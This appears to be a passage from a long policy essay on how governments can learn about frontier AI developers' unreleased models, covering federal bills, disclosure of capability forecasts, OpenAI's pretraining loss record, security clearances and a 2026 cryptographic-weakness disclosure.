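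Regulators need shared methods for measuring risk as well as better staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the comparable reports and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that do not yet exist. If two developers measure the same risk differently, a regulator can't compare their results, even if both fill in the same form.

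The American Enterprise Institute nevertheless considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The objection is also much weaker for simple facts. Officials don't need an agreed measure of catastrophic risk to understand that Birch has a new model, that its staff have used it since 1 January, or that it works for days without human direction. It would be sensible to require developers to report facts like these first. Comparing risk scores could wait until the methods are better.

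### Bills in Congress

Federal law could extend or remove the reporting duties that states impose. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the overridden laws could include all three state laws on frontier developers.

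The GAAIA discussion draft would replace the state laws, but its requirements for safety frameworks and release reports closely follow theirs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also protect whistleblowers and authorise $100 million a year for 2027–2029, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The draft would let the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has a budget of $10 million, pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale. That would partly answer the objection that nobody in government can evaluate the reports.

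Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would shorten the draft's deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and create a public federal register of large developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Three of the bill's four types of critical incident require no harm, so it would be more likely than SB 53 to cover break-ins like those disclosed in July. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes how Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

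By early December, the most prominent bills had become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before a release.

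SAFE would do the most to address a case like Birch's. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, so officials would examine the hidden model before Birch's researchers started using it on 1 January. The regulator could also require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast a developer's models improve.

Congress has not passed any of these bills, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in February 2027, developers might not have to show evaluators a model like Birch's until August 2028.

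## Disclosure of developers' internal forecasts

Evaluators inside Birch could have examined its finished model in January. But the previous August, when Birch's managers were planning the model's training, they must have had some idea of what it would do. Officials who knew then what the managers expected would have had months to prepare.

A *capability forecast* is a developer's estimate of what its future models will be able to do, and when. For example, the developer Birch might think there is a 70% chance that by 1 March it will have a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A forecast differs from a test result, which describes a model that already exists, and from a product plan, which describes what the company intends to sell. Birch could be certain that it will have such a model without planning to sell it.

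Chief executives' public predictions are often too vague to count as forecasts. In October 2025, Altman announced OpenAI's internal goals of having an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that the company might fail. A goal can be more ambitious than what staff expect, and Altman gave no probabilities. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. That was a forecast, but it had no probability and no agreed test of whether it had come true.

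### What developers forecast from

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Further training teaches it to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after pretraining, so lower is better.

Loss falls fairly predictably as developers use more computing power. Researchers call this relationship a *scaling law*, and a common form is

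L = E + A·C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the computing power and E is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. Developers estimate E, A and α from small training runs, then use the formula to predict a large one. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power removes about 11% of the removable loss. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting that model's final loss from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

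Results from small training runs can be misleading, because some improvements in method only help much at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient but large runs four times as efficient. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress on methods every few months, and wants them to publish the data.

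Predicting a model's loss is also easier than predicting what the model will be able to do. To predict abilities, forecasters often extrapolate from results on tasks. METR, for instance, estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. A limit of eight hours now would grow to 64 hours in a year if it doubled every four months, but to about 26 hours if it doubled every seven.

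The choice of test affects the forecast too. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* show progress speeding up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth shows a steady trend, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

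Developers also track how much AI speeds up their own research, since faster research could accelerate all the other trends. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published some of its loss data, and Anthropic published some of its figures on research.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using pretraining loss as a basis for safety standards that developers could share. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they were better able to understand and monitor their models.

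OpenAI measured the losses on its own private code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, they had earlier called this code "a very good held out" test because they knew it had not leaked into the training data.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, where the probability would be about 50%.

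METR fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss, leaving out one internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. An official could make a rough forecast from these rates. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

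Which rate to use depends on why the loss started falling faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. In that case the fast rate might not last, though it might if AI is now speeding up the research itself. OpenAI's researchers probably have a good idea which explanation is right, but an official can't tell from the losses alone.

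The acceleration may also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test data are limited. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces, and it isn't clear that the figures correct for this.

Even a perfect record of pretraining loss would miss much of a developer's progress. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. An official who followed only this measure would have concluded that OpenAI had stalled, when it was making large gains through later training and models that reason before answering.

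Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of this gap for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. So perhaps half of the progress would not show up in the loss, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models like OpenAI's.

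The opposite problem appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss departed from its trend but two broad indices of capability did not. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December, to explain the gap, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

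The record was still useful to officials because it included the internal model that METR left out, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model. Officials could therefore infer that OpenAI had a better model than the one it was selling, and roughly how much better it was at predicting text, which they could not have learned from OpenAI's products. They could not infer what that model could do in a cyberattack or when OpenAI would finish its successor.

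Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The two companies' figures are also hard to compare, because different training data and ways of splitting text into tokens produce different scores. Officials can more safely compare each company's figures with its own earlier ones.

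### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026). Claude also collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these estimates, using a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation.

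The increase is too large to dismiss easily, even if the ratings are rough. An official could reasonably infer that Anthropic was quickly handing more of its research to AI, but not how much faster the research was going. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude was also helping with most of the rest, or lower, if Claude mainly led small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

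Two figures are also a poor basis for a forecast. If Claude's share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 90% around September 2027. If it followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of a new technology often does, it could reach 90% around the end of 2026. Anthropic probably has more frequent measurements, and its managers must have a view on which path is more likely, but the company published no forecast.

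Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company is reporting these figures partly to give governments a better view of AI development. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check the figures, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could establish whether Claude rates its own work too generously.

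Outsiders may still disagree about how to interpret accurate data. METR had earlier charted the progress of Anthropic's models, including some unnamed ones, but was allowed to share very little of the underlying data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and thought it fitted a large jump with Mythos followed by a moderate acceleration. METR had rejected the idea that there was only a jump. A government that relied on either reading would want to see the underlying data.

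### The timeline provision in the EU Code

The European Union comes closest to requiring forecasts. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer must estimate in its safety framework when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest *risk tier* its models have reached. Risk tiers are levels of danger that the developer defines, for example by whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

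The EU AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five working days of its completion. The public gets at most a summary, from which companies can omit sensitive commercial information. No developer appears to have published an estimate made under this provision, although the AI Office may hold several. METR (2025) released a sample framework with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

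A developer can avoid the provision by declining to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. A signatory that defines very broad tiers can honestly report that the next one is years away, even if its models are improving quickly. A signatory whose models have already reached its top tier has no further tier to make an estimate for. Because a framework may go a year between reviews, an estimate could be badly out of date by the time an official reads it.

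### American proposals

In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed four transparency measures in an essay for Time. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety concerns, while Ball was a policy researcher sceptical of much AI regulation, so their agreement attracted attention. They wanted developers to tell the public when a model in development first showed a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, publish their arguments that their models are safe, and protect whistleblowers.

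None of these measures is strictly a forecast, but under the first, the public would have learned about Birch's hidden model once Birch saw what it could do, whether or not Birch planned to sell it.

President Biden's executive order, since revoked, asked companies for their training plans, which officials could have used to make their own forecasts. If a company had reported that its next training run would use ten times as much computing power as its last, officials could have used a scaling law to estimate roughly how much the model would improve. They would have underestimated the improvement if the company had also found better methods.

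The leading bills in Congress focus on testing and blocking models, not on forecasts. But a regulator could hardly use the SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast models improve without some measure of that speed and some idea of what was coming next. The defence authorisation act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to study where AI is heading, but it doesn't require developers to give the committee their forecasts.

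### Why forecasts are hard to police

Officials can't check a forecast by rerunning a test, and a forecast that turns out wrong may still have been honest. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would be of limited use here because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

A regulator could instead score developers' forecasts against what happens. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

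Suppose Birch believes there is a 70% chance that by 1 March it will have a model that can break into a well-defended network, but reports 30% to avoid attention.

| Birch reports | Score if the model arrives (70% likely) | Score if it doesn't (30% likely) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 30% (understated) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

Understating the probability makes Birch's expected score worse by 0.16. If the regulator charged $10 million per point, the understatement would cost Birch an average of $1.6 million, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every 28 hours. Delaying a major product by a month could cost far more. The regulator could raise the charge, but it would also fine honest companies heavily, since an honest 70% forecast has an expected score of 0.21.

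A single event is also weak evidence. By Birch's own estimate, the model has a 30% chance of not arriving in time, in which case the misleading forecast will look better than the honest one. If Birch misreported five independent forecasts in the same way, the misleading set would still score better about 16% of the time. With 20 forecasts, the chance would fall below 2%. But a developer's forecasts are rarely independent, because one failed training run could make several of them wrong. The company might also replace its methods before the regulator has collected 20 results.

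Birch can also influence the outcome. It could finish training a week after the deadline, or delay the test that would show the model had the capability. The developer also often decides whether its own model has reached a given risk tier.

Officials would do better to ask for forecasts that a company has already made for its own use. Before approving the spending, Birch's board presumably saw some estimate of what the model would do. If Birch reported 30% to the government in the same month its budget assumed 70%, an auditor or a whistleblower could show that it had misled officials. But managers who know officials will read their forecasts may write vaguer ones or discuss them only in person.

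### Objections and possible designs

A forecast can reveal a company's strategy as well as its expectations. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. A forecast could be more damaging, because a rival that learned in August what Birch expected to have in January would have time to respond, and might cut short its own safety tests to have it first.

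Securities law complicates public forecasts. US law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, but the protection does not cover initial public offerings. A company preparing to go public might therefore fear that investors would sue over a forecast that a regulator had required it to publish. Forecasts could also move other companies' share prices. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day in January 2025, when investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

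These are good arguments against immediate publication, but weaker ones against telling a regulator in confidence. The forecasts could move markets, but US law already bars federal employees and members of Congress from trading on what they learn through their jobs. Leaks would remain a risk, especially if many agencies had copies.

A regulator could ask every developer the same few questions, so that none could choose a flattering one. For each capability, each developer would give the dates by which it thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. If a developer answered November, January and June, officials would know to arrange testers for the autumn without assuming that the capability would arrive then. They would also learn something if the dates suddenly became earlier from one filing to the next.

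Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose computing power in normalised form. For instance, a developer could report that the share going to internal research had doubled without revealing how many chips it had. A regulator might also want to publish an industry average, but this protects secrets poorly when there are few developers. If three companies filed and the regulator published their average, each could use its own figure to work out the average of the other two.

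Delayed publication would let outsiders check the forecasts' accuracy once they were no longer commercially sensitive. Birch could file its forecast confidentially in August and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. When the forecast came out a year or two later, anyone could confirm that it was the original and compare it with what Birch had built. But a legislator voting in the autumn right after the filing would still have to rely on whatever the regulator was allowed to pass on.

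## Security clearances, classified channels and exchanges of staff

If officials classify what a developer tells them, they can share it only with people who have a security clearance. A *personal clearance* is a government's decision that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level, which in the US is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Investigators check the person's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. Almost everyone who gets a US clearance is a US citizen. A *facility clearance* is the equivalent for a company, which has to show that it can store secrets safely and that foreign owners don't control it. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for particular work.

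Even people with clearances may see a secret only if their job requires it, which officials call having a *need to know*. A Top Secret clearance doesn't entitle a cyber defence engineer to read about nuclear tests.

Suppose the NSA learns that foreign spies are trying to steal the weights of Birch's hidden model. Birch has 40 security engineers, but only two have clearances. The NSA can brief those two, but they can't tell the other 38 what to look for. To avoid this problem, agencies often write an unclassified version of the warning that leaves out how they learned of the threat, such as a list of internet addresses to block. But engineers who don't know where a warning came from may find it hard to judge how seriously to take it.

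Companies hesitate to share secrets with the government too. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets commits a crime, but punishing the employee doesn't undo the harm once a rival has them, and officials sometimes go on to work for rivals. In its June order, the White House made government access to covered models subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, presumably for this reason.

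### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

Anthropic's engineers can't easily work out whether their model Claude can reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons, because they don't know which details are secret and the people who do aren't allowed to tell them. US law also treats some information about weapon design as classified no matter who produces it, so a chatbot could in principle generate classified information using only public textbooks.

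In 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a Top Secret computing environment. The NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student asking for help with homework. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in a preliminary test on a few hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. A test that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of around 1%, which would mean flagging many harmless conversations in widespread use.

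The government was able to question a model on subjects that Anthropic's own staff couldn't discuss, and Anthropic got a usable classifier without learning any weapon designs. The public learned much less, because Anthropic described the classifier but not what the NNSA had found in the classified tests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that a model might do well on such tests simply because nobody had trained it on sensitive nuclear data.

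### Models on classified networks

Intelligence agencies also learn about frontier models by using them. Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated Top Secret network for US agencies in 2024, and Anthropic announced versions of Claude for classified work in 2025. Analysts who use a model every day learn its strengths and failings. But the developer normally can't see their queries, so it hears about a failure only if someone is allowed to describe it.

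The classified cyber benchmark creates a similar problem. The White House told agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which lets officials decide how much to share. They could tell Birch that its model is covered without saying which attacks the model carried out, and Birch would not know what to fix. No public account describes officials sharing a result in this way.

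Software flaws are easier to share, since a company can repair one without knowing who found it. The same order set up a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA work with volunteers from industry to confirm flaws and distribute repairs.

In 2026 the Pentagon complicated these channels by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a designation is meant to keep a company's products out of defence work, but it can also cut off information. A company keeps its facility clearance only while it has classified work that requires one. If the Pentagon sponsored the clearance and then cancelled the work, the company's staff could lose their access at a time when both sides had something urgent to discuss.

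That doesn't seem to have happened to Anthropic, at least not completely. The NNSA is outside the Pentagon, and the NSA, which is part of it, used Mythos anyway. Anthropic later told the NSA about some of its most sensitive research. The arrangement was a fragile basis for a warning system because it depended on officials in one part of the Pentagon working with a company that another part was trying to exclude.

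### The cryptographic weaknesses

Most encryption on the internet relies on one of two kinds of mathematical problem. RSA uses the difficulty of factoring large numbers, while elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and needs much shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so NIST has published *post-quantum* standards based on other mathematics. Organisations have been switching slowly. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a presidential order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish.

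From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

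On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Officials did not publicly confirm any discoveries until 2 December, when the NSA urged owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. In a separate statement with CISA and ONCD, it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the advice the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, an academic cryptographer, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

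On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, in which the companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said that the post-quantum standards were not affected, and that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

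Without the missing dates, outsiders cannot check whether "promptly" is accurate, or tell how long two companies knew of a weakness in the internet's security before any government did. Reporting the weakness was also apparently voluntary. California, for example, requires developers to report four kinds of incident, and discovering a mathematical weakness is not one of them.

### How an outsider could judge the claim

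Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library for the Go programming language, tried to work out the secret from the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he noticed that the agency had told operators to look for several algorithms, including most elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, but not RSA. He concluded that these curves, including the very common P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed.

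Ryan Hurst read the same list and was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred RSA and a larger curve, so he would have expected the same choices even without a new attack.

Their disagreement is about how likely the NSA was to publish that list anyway. Suppose an observer thought there was a 10% chance that P-256 was weak, and was sure that the NSA would publish such a list if P-256 was weak. If there was a 90% chance that the NSA would publish the list even with no new attack, seeing it should raise the observer's estimate only to about 11%. If that chance was only 20%, the estimate should rise to about 36%.

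Other evidence arrived within days. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was "broken". Cryptographers use that word whenever an attack is significantly faster than it should be. Breaking P-256 ought to take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ would count as a break, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to carry it out. The same machine could complete an attack of 2⁶⁴ steps in 18 seconds. Nobody without inside knowledge could tell where in this range the secret attack fell, if it was an attack on P-256 at all.

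Actions that cost money are better evidence than statements. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to switch to post-quantum encryption in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. Companies probably would not take on that much work just to impress regulators. But some of them may have acted on the NSA's advice without knowing about the attack themselves, in which case their haste adds little evidence beyond the NSA's statement. British officials' confirmation that the discovery was real is stronger evidence, though they too had learned of it from the US.

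The best check would be to watch the attack work. Anthropic allowed something like this in July 2026, when it published two attacks found with Mythos (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication was safe. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover the keys. The AES result was harder to check because it was only a speed-up. A computer can check a proof of such a result, but a human expert still has to make sure the theorem means what its authors think it means.

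A company could in principle prove the December finding without revealing its method. Independent cryptographers could generate a key on a smaller curve that no one was known to be able to break, and ask the company for the secret half. A correct answer would be convincing, but rivals and spy agencies would also learn that the attack was practical and roughly how strong it was.

### Clearances for mathematicians

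The NSA is considering a rule that people in the AI industry need a clearance to do sensitive cryptographic research, according to two anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. The sources said another proposed rule would give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, with Anthropic's pause dating from October. It isn't clear whether the proposals would be binding, or who would enforce them.

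Governments usually require clearances for people who work on government secrets, not for people who do mathematics in a private company. One source warned that officials might classify some foreign cryptographers' work, leaving them unable to read it. AI companies employ many foreigners, so if officials classified AI research, the companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve the research for Americans.

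Altman told a podcast that encryption was a "special case" and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". Yet OpenAI's joint statement with Anthropic, published the day before, cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the restrictions are bound to fail because foreign companies will do the work instead.

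The pause could also leave the government less informed. Officials learned about the weaknesses because the companies were looking for them. If the companies stop looking, the NSA will have nothing to get a first look at unless it can do the research itself.

The NSA also has an interest in keeping weaknesses secret, because they help it break other people's codes, which is part of its job. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, but Soghoian believes the process favours secrecy.

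### Hiring people who know

Governments can also hire people who already have this knowledge. In mid-2023, Britain's technology department had one full-time frontier AI researcher, according to Ian Hogarth, the first chair of the taskforce that became UK AISI. By 2025, the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It advertised salaries of up to £145,000, high for the civil service, and recruited senior people such as Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI.

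The US centre has recruited from the same companies on a smaller scale. Paul Christiano, who once led a safety team at OpenAI, became the centre's head of AI safety in 2024, and Collin Burns, who was briefly its director, came from Anthropic. The centre's $10 million budget would pay for only 40 people if each cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, with nothing left for computers. The highest ordinary federal salaries are just under $200,000, and leading researchers can earn several times that at a developer.

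Special hiring schemes are meant to avoid slow recruitment. The US Tech Force, which began in December 2025, aims to bring about 1,000 technologists into government, typically for two years. The June executive order directed the federal personnel office to expand its hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

In a *secondment*, a company temporarily lends an employee to a government, or a government lends one to a company. A long-standing US law lets universities and some non-profits lend staff to federal agencies for two years, or up to four with an extension, but it doesn't cover ordinary companies. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for companies. The Army went further in June 2025 and made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer.

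A recruit from Birch would know which questions to ask about a hidden model, unlike a congressional aide taking notes at a briefing. The recruit could also guess where in a set of test results a company would put the bad news. But they would still owe Birch confidentiality, so they couldn't tell officials what was in training, and their knowledge would go out of date within months. A secondee from Birch would have fresh knowledge, but would return to the company knowing how the government tests models and what it worries about.

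### Recusal and shareholdings

A US official who works on a matter that would directly and predictably affect the value of their own shares can go to prison. For someone who used to work at Birch, the main federal rules are roughly these:

| The official's situation | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Still owns Birch shares | Stay out of matters that would affect their value, unless an exemption or waiver applies |
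| Sold the shares, but left Birch less than a year ago | Normally stay out of cases in which Birch is a party, unless the agency authorises it |
| Received a special leaving payment of more than $10,000 | Stay out of such cases for two years |
| Is negotiating to return to Birch | Stay out of matters that affect Birch |
| Has left government | Never represent Birch to the government on a specific case they worked on |

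One exemption allows an official to hold up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in a company that is a party to the case. It doesn't cover shares in private companies, and many AI researchers receive much of their pay in such shares.

Britain relies more on case-by-case decisions. Civil servants must declare relevant interests and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic before becoming chair, and when he took the job he agreed to measures for managing conflicts of interest.

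These rules are sensible, but they take away some of the benefit of hiring from developers. Testers hired from Birch know the company best, but they normally can't test its model for their first year. If a centre has 12 testers and four came from Birch in the past year, only eight can work on the model. An agency can waive the restriction when it badly needs someone's expertise, but the conflict of interest also matters most in those cases.

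The rules do less about jobs that an official only hopes to get. Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025. Nothing suggests that she favoured the company while in office. But a tester who might want to work for a developer in two years has a reason not to antagonise it, and doesn't have to step aside until job talks begin.

### Who loses sight

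Members of Congress can receive classified information without a clearance because of their office, but their staff need one. The executive branch also has much control over which committees hear what. Anthropic and OpenAI gave House staff classified briefings in April. A member who learned in such a meeting that P-256 was weak could not warn voters, or easily ask an outside cryptographer whether the briefing made sense.

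Federal judges don't need clearances either, and can read secret evidence in private. But they usually hesitate to overrule officials who say disclosure would harm national security, and the other side's lawyers may not see the evidence they have to answer. Protect Democracy faces this problem in its lawsuit over the August framework. Companies can face it too, because one US procurement law lets the Pentagon limit what it reveals about its reasons for excluding a supplier.

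Smaller companies are at a disadvantage because they have no agency to sponsor them. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, got a briefing on the cryptographic discovery. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal," and explained that he couldn't give all the details. Valsorda, whose code many companies rely on, had to infer what to fix from a public list.

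NIST, which sets the civilian standards, was hardly more helpful. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It was probably referring to separate work on those standards that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Soghoian notes that NIST named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the private disclosures. He understands that the experts who know more have promised secrecy and could lose access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke.

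Journalists had to rely on anonymous officials and on experts who were guessing. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes mixed messages that left even specialists unsure how serious the threat was. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, some delays that looked like companies' decisions may have been the government's, and part of the government knows considerably more about unreleased models than Congress or the public has been able to learn.

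Governments and developers can keep findings partly or temporarily secret. Before publishing its November research, Anthropic showed it to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. The panel then told the public that the result was interesting but no threat to systems in use. Soghoian wants officials to brief independent cryptographers on the secret findings too, and let them speak publicly. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Replacing the internet's encryption takes much longer, but officials could still set a date for publishing the details and explain any delay.

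## Governments outside the United States

Britain's cyber agency could confirm in December 2026 that the secret cryptographic discovery was real because the US government had told the agency about it. Anthropic and OpenAI had gone to the NSA first. Governments without close intelligence ties to Washington probably found out from the NSA's public advice.

Few governments have a frontier developer at home, so most can see an unreleased model only if an American company agrees to show it to them and the US government allows it. In June 2026, the US government restricted even some finished models. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* notes that an export-control order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest systems. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the administration was also choosing which companies could use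 new models early.

In October, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). If those reports go to US agencies, other governments will have to ask the US government for them.

### How Britain got access

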